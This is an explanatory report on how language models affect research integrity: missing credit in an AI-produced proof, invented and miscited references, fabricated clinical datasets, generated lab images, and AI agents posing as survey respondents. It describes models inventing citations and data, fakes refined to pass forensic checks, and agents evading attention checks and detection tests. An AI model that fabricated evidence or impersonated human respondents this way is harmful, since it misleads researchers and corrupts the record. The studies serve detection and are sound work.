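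A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, made the clearest finding of missing credit. OpenAI had asked it to assess a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof passed their tests, but that the earlier work it builds on "is not properly credited".

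They did not name that work or call the omission plagiarism. That work is separate from the rival attempt by Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, which the physics blog 4gravitons describes. According to OpenAI's timeline, its result came before the pair posted their unfinished work, and researchers don't have to credit a competitor whose work they didn't draw on.

OpenAI had submitted the proof in a form that a computer can check line by line. A computer check can show whether each step follows from the last, but not who first thought of it. To find that out, someone who knows the field has to read the written version, which runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

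OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes manuscripts like this one as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts help turn into scientific understanding. On that view, the credits can come later. But OpenAI announced the result as a discovery, and people start deciding who deserves credit as soon as they hear such an announcement.

Douglas and colleagues initially withheld the proof while they checked its correctness and attribution. They still think a short, fixed delay is useful, but on 25 November they released everything they were still withholding because they felt the wider physics community should set the policy. There is a good case for early release, particularly for establishing credit, because the people most likely to recognise an uncredited idea are those who had it first, and they can't do so until they see the proof. With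 the Astra results, this took only a few days.

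## How do invented references get into papers, and how common are they?

Language models can leave out a citation, which denies credit to whoever did the work, and they can also cite papers that don't exist. These invented references are easier to count than most of a model's mistakes, because anyone with a search engine can check whether a cited paper exists.

### The parts of an invented reference

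A model without a search tool generates references from probable tokens, like the rest of its text. For a famous paper, the training text contained the same authors, title and journal together many times, so the most probable tokens usually reproduce the real record. For an obscure paper, the training text may have often linked the authors' names with the topic but contained the exact record only once, or never. The model then completes the reference with a likely title, year and page numbers.

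*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, analyses a reference that a model generated in a 2025 study. The reference credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions".

| Part of the reference | Why it looks right |
|---|---|
| First author, Schleider | Has published research on single-session interventions for teenage mental health |
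| Co-authors, Abel and Weisz | Have published papers with Schleider |
| Title | Shares words with the titles of papers these authors really wrote |
| Journal, *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | Is a real journal in the right field |
| Volume 18, pages 351–378 | The volume is plausible for 2022, and the pages are plausible for the volume |
| DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper online | Begins like the journal's other DOIs, but leads to no publication |

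Schleider is a real expert on this topic and the journal exists, so a reader would have to search for the full title or the DOI to discover that the reference is invented. DOIs are especially hard for a model to get right because they begin with a predictable pattern but often end in an arbitrary string of digits that nobody could infer from the topic. In a test that Naddaf and Quill describe, researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders, with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% of the references were invented. Of the rest, 45% contained errors, often a wrong or invalid DOI.

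### Corrupted and inherited references

Authors can end up with an invented reference without asking a model to find one. Suppose the hospital team has read all 60 papers it cites, and asks a model to put the list into the journal's style. Ordinary reference software rearranges stored fields by fixed rules, but a language model generates the whole list again. It will probably copy most entries exactly, but it can replace an unusual title with a more common phrase, or make up a DOI where the new style calls for one and the original entry has none. Naddaf and Quill warn that authors in a rush may not notice that a model has rephrased titles, changed DOIs or added references. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, says translation tools can do similar damage.

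Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found a reference like this to his own work when Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find possible references and that the authors had checked them all. Duane called this one "a corrupted citation" that got in by accident during drafting. The journal has since corrected it.

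Databases can spread references to nonexistent papers too, and did so long before chatbots. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from other papers' reference lists, so a work can have an entry there even if nobody wrote it. A well-known example is "The art of writing a scientific article", a made-up reference that the publisher Elsevier used to show authors the correct format. Some authors apparently left it in when they filled in the template, and it has collected hundreds of citations. A researcher who finds such an entry sees a title, authors and a citation count, which look like good evidence that the paper exists.

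### An audit of 111 million references

The largest audit so far is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of full-text biomedical journal articles.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the title of each reference in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work, and matched 95.1%. Many of the rest cited something other than academic work, or had a title that the software had extracted badly. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched. Searching again with cleaner titles reduced this to 1.54%. They then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar, and accepted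 a reference if they found a clearly matching record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

Some real references fail all of these steps, so Zhao and colleagues don't treat every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. They take the earlier level as the rate of ordinary error and count only the excess. For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 0.9% were unmatched later, the estimate of invented references would be 0.4%. Like the excess-word studies, this method estimates a total but can't identify individual cases.

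The last two columns of the table show the percentage-point growth in the share of papers with a few unmatched references and in the share with many.

| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Growth in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
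| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PMC | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

If these trends lasted until December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PMC, whose papers have been through peer review, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total. Its rate of invented references is low, but it is by far the largest archive.

The count of invented SSRN references looks too small for its rate. If 767 invented references are 1.91% of the total, the total is only about 40,000. But the study includes 26.8 million SSRN references, which would be almost 400,000 a month if they were spread evenly from 2020 on. Reference data for recent papers may arrive late, in which case the true count is higher.

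Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because they check only whether a cited title exists. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors or a false DOI passes their check.

The increase could also be overstated if databases are slow to add new work. A paper cited in 2025 may have come out only weeks before, while one cited in 2021 has had years to be indexed, so the unmatched share would rise toward the present even if nobody invented references. The Google Scholar step should remove much of this effect, and slow indexing would not explain why the rate is higher where language models are more common. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated language model use and invented references was 0.44, and individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

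The growth was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although many researchers were already using language models to help with their writing in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because getting references from a model became normal only once AI search and research assistants arrived. This is plausible, but the data don't show which tool an author used.

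### Many papers with a few, or a few papers with many?

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the increase is spread across many papers rather than caused mostly by a few reckless authors, because the share of papers with a few unmatched references grew much faster than the share with mostly unmatched ones. If they are right, a typical affected paper has a mostly sound reference list with one or two entries that nobody checked.

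This holds fairly well for arXiv and PMC, but less well for SSRN. The share of SSRN papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points. If their reference lists were of average length, those papers added at least 1.0 point to the unmatched share of all references. The much larger group of lightly affected papers added at most 0.74 points. So a small number of heavily affected papers could account for about half of the invented references on SSRN, even though most affected papers contain only a few.

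Authors who cite invented work tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each last author, often the senior member of the team, had published by 2022, and compared the counts with those for papers from the same time and field. Last authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less on PMC. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice a false title, and in a small team fewer people read the reference list.

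By 2025 these authors had largely caught up with the comparison group in number of papers published. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers produce a lot of unreliable work. But the comparison did not match authors by career stage. Early-career researchers usually increase their output faster than established ones, so some of the catching up would probably have happened without language models.

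### Who gets the credit

Many invented references also have invented authors. In Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data, author names in invented references were 22% less likely to match a real researcher's profile. When the names did match, they belonged to people with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers cited in comparable real references, and male names were 6.4 percentage points more common. This fits how a model generates references, since the name that appears most often with a topic in the training text is also the one it is most likely to produce.

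These researchers may gain little directly, because a citation of a nonexistent paper doesn't count toward any real one. The real references in the same lists could matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that these also leaned toward prominent authors, compared with the reference lists of similar papers without invented references. If models suggested those references too, established researchers are getting extra citations from thousands of papers that contain no detectable error. But the comparison doesn't rule out that inexperienced authors are more likely to cite famous people, with or without a model.

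### What moderators and journals remove

arXiv's moderators screen submissions for basic suitability, with help from automated tools, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were evidently rejecting many of the worst manuscripts for other reasons. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation and appeared on the site.

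Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions in PMC. They report that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Journals therefore rarely remove invented references from papers they accept, but this sample can't be used to estimate how many papers with such references they reject, because it leaves out every preprint that journals turned down.

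Journals may reject many submissions because of invented references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers, finds about ten times as many suspect citations when it screens submissions as when it analyses published work. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and publishers may choose their more troubled journals for trials, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless publishers remove many of the suspect citations before publication.

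A journal's prestige offers only limited protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PMC into ten groups by scientific impact. The lowest group had the highest rate of invented references and the top group had the lowest, but rates in the middle groups varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

Invented references that remain in papers can mislead other people. The share of works listed on Google Scholar that Zhao and colleagues can't link to any real publication has risen steeply since 2024. An author who looks up a suspicious title there may find an entry that exists only because another author cited the same invented work. Zhao and colleagues' method has this weakness too, because it accepts a title that several papers have cited and so misses invented references that are cited often enough.

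### Why other counts give different figures

*Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. According to Naddaf and Quill, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases were unclear, often because they cited regional journals in other languages. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 (about 1.6%) holds for the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference.

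*Nature*'s figure is a count of papers across the whole literature, while Zhao and colleagues' similar figure of 146,932 is a count of references in four archives. The PMC papers in their sample average 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per 100 papers. *Nature* found fewer than two affected papers per 100. Either the affected papers have eight or nine invented references each, or the hand check missed many affected papers.

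*Nature*'s count of 65 almost certainly missed some publications with invalid references. The journalists stopped after checking 100, though the software had flagged a few hundred more as carrying some risk. If they had checked 300 more and found an invalid reference in one in five, the total would have nearly doubled. The sample also came entirely from big publishers, which have more money for checking references than small ones do. But *Nature* had no pre-ChatGPT count for comparison, so a few of the 65 may be human errors. Grounded AI's Nick Morley says the mistakes of 2025 are a different kind from those the company saw before language models became common, which suggests that human error isn't the main cause.

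Studies of computer science conferences have found higher shares. Naddaf and Quill describe a study by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three conferences. The share with at least one potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo looked at four other conferences from 2025 and estimated the share at 2–6%. Higher figures are unsurprising because computer scientists use language models heavily. But Bienz and colleagues also counted references with rephrased titles, and some of those probably began as real references that a model garbled.

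Some automatic checkers ask a language model to judge whether a reference is real. If the model has older training data, the results can show a surge of invented references in recent years even if there was none. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of such checkers, compared how often they wrongly flagged real papers from 2021–2023 and from 2024–2025. Most of the models flagged far more of the recent papers, but two with more recent training data did not. Zhao and colleagues looked up titles in databases, and *Nature*'s journalists did the final check themselves, so this error doesn't explain their results.

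In 2025, invented references probably made up well under 1% of all references in most fields, though more in the social sciences, and appeared in a few percent of papers. Even at these low rates, they add up to more than a hundred thousand in a year.

### Do better models end the problem?

The often-quoted rates of invented references come from old models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) tested whether models could find the studies behind 11 published reviews of a shoulder condition. A reference counted as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard.

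Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invented references. Walters and Wilder's result was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou retested on 20 models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the newer models' results and compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with its original size.

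They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect was left. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. Those that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgment. For example, models that grade text now favour their own output more strongly than the original study found.

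Queen and Zou chose well-known findings, and developers have good reason to fix well-known weaknesses, so less famous ones may last longer. The definition of "expired" is also generous for references. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a model that invented one reference in ten would still meet it. The best models do far better, with rates at or near zero in the study's results, according to Turner's (2026) blog post *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*. But Queen and Zou note that some of the models they tested still invent references, and they class false statements about niche subjects as weakened rather than expired. An author who uses an older or smaller model on an obscure topic is therefore still at risk.

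These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that invented references kept rising through August 2025, even as models improved. But the number that reaches print depends on authors as well as models:

invented share in print = share of references taken from a model × share of those that are invented × share of the invented ones that nobody catches

Suppose that in 2023 authors took 1% of their references from a model, half of those were invented, and wary authors caught 90% of the false ones. Invented references would then make up 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05%, of references in print. If authors later took 30% of their references from a better model that invented only 2%, but trusted it more and caught only half of the false ones, the share would be 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.3%. The later model invents references 25 times less often, but the share in print is six times as high.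 These made-up numbers show how both studies can be right. Heavier use can't offset better models forever, though, because if the invention rate falls to nearly zero in the tools most authors use, the share in print has to fall too.

That fall will take time to show up in journals, because papers appear long after authors write them. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured a related delay in studies that evaluate language models. In 2024, the median model tested was 504 days old when a journal article appeared and 226 days old when a preprint did, so journals probably add many months. If other fields are as slow, many journal articles from 2026 contain references that authors collected with models from 2025 or earlier. Zhao and colleagues' data stop before the newest models came out. Repeating their count on papers from late 2026 would show whether the rise has ended.

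### Real papers in the wrong place

Models that seldom invent a paper can still cite the wrong one. In a study by Shin and colleagues, described in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), three models from 2026 wrote 270 review articles on heart medicine with web search switched on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the faulty references, or roughly ten of the 8,050 checked, were entirely invented, while 77% had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

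Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain. A wrong number in a reference doesn't prove this kind of miscitation, since the author and title may be right and only the link wrong. A reader can still find the paper by searching for its title. It is more serious when the paper is real and every detail of the reference is correct, but the paper doesn't support the sentence. For example, the hospital team might write that naps reduce nurses' medication errors and cite a genuine study that measured only how sleepy the nurses felt.

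People cited real papers for claims those papers didn't support long before language models existed, so measuring how much models have added to the problem would require a baseline like the one Zhao and colleagues used for titles. They consider unsupported citations more common than invented ones and much harder to detect. Looking up the title of the sleepiness study would only confirm that it exists. To find the team's mistake, someone would have to read the study and notice that it never measured medication errors.

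## Can language models fabricate data that pass as real?

A language model can produce convincing fake measurements in minutes. This used to take statistical skill and patience, since a trial of 300 patients involves thousands of values that have to fit together. Fake measurements are harder to check than fake references, because the data behind a published table often stay on the researchers' own computers and reviewers mostly take them on trust. Related tools can generate images of experiments or fill in questionnaires, sometimes without the researcher's knowledge.

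### A fake eye trial

In November 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, to create data for a clinical trial that never took place. This version of GPT-4 could write and run Python code, so it could do proper statistics as well as generate plausible text.

The imaginary patients had keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and the trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant. Penetrating keratoplasty (PK) replaces all the damaged layers of the cornea, while deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty (DALK) leaves the innermost layer in place. The researchers asked for data in which DALK worked better, and got data on 160 men and 140 women that showed better eyesight and corneal scans after DALK than after PK. A real trial of 77 patients, reported in 2010, had found that the two operations gave similar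 results for up to two years.

*Nature*'s news team asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the file. According to AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), a repost of the *Nature* article, Wilkinson thought the data would look real to an untrained eye. But many patients had a name that didn't fit their recorded sex, and far too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Measurements before and after surgery were also uncorrelated. With most treatments, patients who start out worse tend to end up somewhat worse than others, and this correlation disappears if a program generates each column separately.

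*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a blog post by a scientist who later worked with the Italian team, reports more problems with the file. It had no missing values, and surgeons had supposedly done routine operations at weekends. Unlike Wilkinson and Lu, the scientist didn't expect eyesight before and after surgery to be strongly correlated, because a good transplant might restore sight more or less regardless of how bad it was before. Judging whether a pattern is suspicious can take medical knowledge as well as statistics.

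### What a digit test can show

The check on the ages relies on the fact that the last digit of a person's age is close to random in a group with a wide range of ages. Suppose a file contains 300 ages. If all ten digits are equally likely, about 60 ages should end in 7 or 8, and 240 in something else. Suppose that 100 end in 7 or 8. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what one would expect:

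χ² = (100 − 60)² / 60 + (200 − 240)² / 240 = 26.7 + 6.7 = 33.3

The test has one degree of freedom because the first count determines the second, so chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5% of samples and above 33.3 less than once in 100 million samples. The second probability overstates the evidence if the investigator picked 7 and 8 after looking at the data, since there are 45 possible pairs of digits. Multiplying it by 45 gives about one in three million, which is still far too small to attribute to chance.

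An uneven spread of final digits doesn't prove fraud, however. People round numbers, so genuine blood pressure readings may end in zero far more often than expected. A trial that enrols only people aged 65 to 69 will have no ages ending in 0 to 4.

Some investigators also use Benford's law, which concerns a number's first digit rather than its last. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the expected share of numbers beginning with digit a as log₁₀((a + 1)/a), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. The law suits quantities that range from very small to very large, such as the populations of towns, but not the ages of adult patients, few of which begin with 1.

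Digit tests also need a lot of data. If 10 of 30 ages end in 7 or 8, the proportion is the same as before, but χ² is only 3.33, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. And if someone changes a few values in a genuine dataset, the rest keep their natural digits and correlations, so there is little for a test to detect.

Another common check, the GRIM test, determines whether a reported average is mathematically possible. If 25 nurses each report a whole number of errors, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so 2.33 can't be right. The test can catch someone who invents an average, but not someone who generates data for 25 fake nurses and calculates the average correctly. Language models have made generating such data much easier.

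People fabricated trials before they could use chatbots to do it. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) cites an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44% of them. That share may be much higher than in medicine generally, especially if the editors mostly asked for data from trials they already doubted. The audit still suggests that many fakes had flaws an expert could find, but the same article warns that fabricated data can be plausible enough to raise no flags.

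### Better fakes

The Italian team and several colleagues then tried to remove the flaws. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) invented three eye studies and had GPT-4o generate 12 datasets for them. Signs of fabrication appeared in 103 of 304 forensic checks (34%). Many of these signs had also appeared in 2023, including mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations.

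The team used these results to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, which generated another 12 datasets. This time the datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four of the 12 passed as authentic. The other eight still had oddities, such as suspiciously shaped distributions, that an investigator could follow up. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, genuine data would fail about 15 of 304 by chance, so the improved fakes may have failed no more often than genuine data would.

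The experiment also shows that people fabricating data can use a list of forensic tests to learn which mistakes to avoid. Bernd Pulverer, chief editor of *EMBO Reports*, had warned in 2023 that people could easily use AI to get around such screening once they knew what it checked for.

Researchers have tested newer models mainly on honest uses of synthetic data. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) gave three models summary statistics from 1,000 real hip fracture patients in Japan, such as the average age and length of stay. They asked each model for 1,000 synthetic patients with clinically plausible relationships between the variables, but did not supply the real correlations. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the averages almost exactly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close, and GPT-5.6 Sol was further off. The correlations were much less accurate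 than the averages. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Pair of measurements | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Ability to do daily tasks at admission and at discharge | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

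A doctor might notice that Claude's first figure is wrong, since patients who stay longer normally get more rehabilitation. Few people would notice that 0.600 should be 0.357 without similar real data to compare it with.

Momosaki and colleagues generated only one dataset per model and did not try to improve it, so their results are a poor guide to what a determined forger could do. The results are better evidence of how misleading synthetic data can be even when no one intends to deceive. A statistical model fitted to patients generated by Claude explained 63% of the variation in how well other Claude-generated patients functioned at discharge. On the real patients, its predictions were worse than guessing the average for everyone. The team recommends synthetic data for tasks such as testing analysis code before researchers can access confidential records, and advises against using these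 datasets to estimate treatment effects.

### Blots, tissue and an impossible rat

The best-known AI-generated scientific image would not have fooled a careful reader. *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024), published in February 2024, included a diagram of a rat with absurdly large genitals and labels that were not real words. The journal, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, had accepted the paper 41 days after receiving it. Readers complained, and the journal retracted the paper the same month because the work did not meet its "standards of editorial and scientific rigor".

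The paper was a review of other people's research, and the rat was an illustration rather than an experimental result. So the case is evidence of careless editing more than of convincing fabrication. A more serious fake would look like an ordinary result, and people are much worse at recognising fakes of that kind.

Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, showed 816 students eight real and eight generated images of mouse kidney tissue. Students who had worked with tissue images classified 69.3% correctly and the others 54.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had adapted the image generator using as few as three real pictures, though images based on 15 were harder to spot. The "experts" were undergraduates, so a pathologist might do better, but the participants also knew that some of the images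 were fake, which journal reviewers usually aren't told.

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested more experienced people on images from a newer system. They had ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter 52 real images from published studies to show the opposite result. The images were tumour photographs and western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. The 24 reviewers, who all had PhDs and more than five years' research experience, judged 50.5% of the images correctly. They called about 38% of both the real and the altered images fake.

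The researchers made 5 to 10 attempts at a typical image and threw away the failures, so the study can't show how often a single attempt would succeed. That matters little for fraud, because a forger can also keep the best version. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers saw images without the rest of a paper. In a real review, they might notice that a blot didn't fit the other experiments.

Detection software did better than people in the same test, but not well enough to settle a case. The researchers scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best of three commercial detectors scored 0.790 and the worst 0.485.

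These tools were for general images, as were the free ones tested earlier in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025). The most sensitive of the free tools, Is It AI?, caught 96% of generated blots but also flagged 46% of genuine ones. If one blot in 20 were fake, only about 10% of its flags would be right. Training detectors on scientific images may help, but *SciFigDetect* (2026), a collection of generated scientific figures for testing detectors, reports that existing detectors failed badly on kinds of figures they had not been trained on. An editor who doubts a blot will usually learn more from the original, uncropped image than from a detector's score.

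### Answers that no person gave

A researcher can also publish fabricated data without knowing it. In September 2025, a podiatry team opened an online survey and expected about 60 responses. The survey had 32 after three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 during the fourth. The team suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, according to *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research*.

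A few dozen false responses among a thousand are harder to notice than a flood like this. Many studies recruit through companies such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people small sums to answer questions. Some participants paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. Others could give an AI agent the link and let it fill in the whole survey. In principle, an agent could hold its own account with a survey company and find studies without human help.

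Researchers have long used attention checks to catch careless participants, for example by telling them to select "disagree" on a particular line. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent to test whether such checks still worked. The system used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and posed as a different invented person for each survey. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It usually declined tasks that few people could do, such as writing FORTRAN code.

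The model imitated a person imperfectly. It named about 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers too high for a typical participant. But a survey company using only the standard checks would almost certainly have accepted its answers.

Small numbers of false answers can change a close result. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, with about 1,600 participants each, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have reversed which candidate was ahead. A lead of one percentage point among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. Seventeen dishonest humans would have the same effect, but software might supply the answers more cheaply, if it could get the necessary accounts.

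Westwood also gave the system a well-known political science experiment about support for attacking democracies and non-democracies. It correctly identified the study's purpose in 85% of trials in one version and 96% in the other. Human participants sometimes work out what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. If language models do this more reliably, experiments contaminated by their answers could appear to confirm false theories.

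Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a commercial platform, where companies check identities and devices and track each account's behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can repeat the test. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their argument about accounts is still good, but platform checks don't protect surveys with a public link, like the podiatry team's.

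### How many respondents are machines?

In early work, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites their finding that up to 24% did so even after researchers asked them not to. But summarising is tedious work that chatbots do well, so workers may have less reason to use one for questions about their own opinions.

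Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. The 2025 preprint on "LLM pollution" reported that up to 45% of submissions in its authors' own lab evidently came from language models. The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, says that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something. This is much weaker evidence of language model use, because people copy text for many reasons, such as looking up a word.

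Three more recent studies compared platforms using different signs of AI use:

| Study | What counted as a sign of AI | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Repeated pasting, or the participant's own admission | 8% | 83.7% |
| Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), on a study funded by Prolific | Text flagged by Prolific's own detection tool | Under 1% across 12 companies | About 16% |
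| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Failing any of five tests | 6% | 41% |

MTurk was far worse in all the studies, but the percentages depend heavily on the method. Xu and Malkin had only about 50 participants in each of these groups and no way to confirm who had used a chatbot. Their method also includes people who wrote their own answer and had a model polish it. Among the MTurk participants, 41% had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

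The Prolific-funded study looked for responses written entirely by a machine. Its tool had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but outsiders can't test the tool. Westwood declined to take part in the study. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon therefore thinks old-fashioned survey bots wrote most of the flagged responses.

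Zhang and colleagues provide the most convincing estimates because they also measured false alarms. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, which included checks for unnatural typing and for answers that followed instructions in invisible text. If the tests caught every machine and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, the true share of machines would be about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk. The Prolific figure is close enough to the in-person result that there could have been no machines there. Some of the failures on both platforms probably came from people who pasted in answers.

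The tests detected every survey completed by three commercial agents working alone and by six custom-built agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never detected a seventh custom-built agent, whose designer knew all the tests. That agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so nobody could profit by using it to collect the payments. Someone who wanted to sway a poll might still pay that much.

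False responses also changed the results. Participants rated how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

New tests can use questions that machines answer differently from people, rather than questions that machines get wrong. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) used 11 classic questions about judgment, including one that asks people to predict the next colour in a roulette game after four blues in a row. A simple classifier, trained on answers from 914 people and a range of language models, distinguished people from models it had not seen in training with an average AUC of 0.993. Its AUC against Westwood's system was 0.983. Three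 questions worked about as well as all 11. But nobody had designed Westwood's system to pass these questions, and Zhang and colleagues' seventh agent suggests that the classifier's performance could fall sharply once someone does.

Dishonest people also remain a problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found social media groups where people traded advice on getting into surveys, and posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. Much of what looked like bot answers came from people in other countries who knew little English. Such people can now use a chatbot to write fluent answers, so poor English may no longer reveal them.

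### Simulating participants openly

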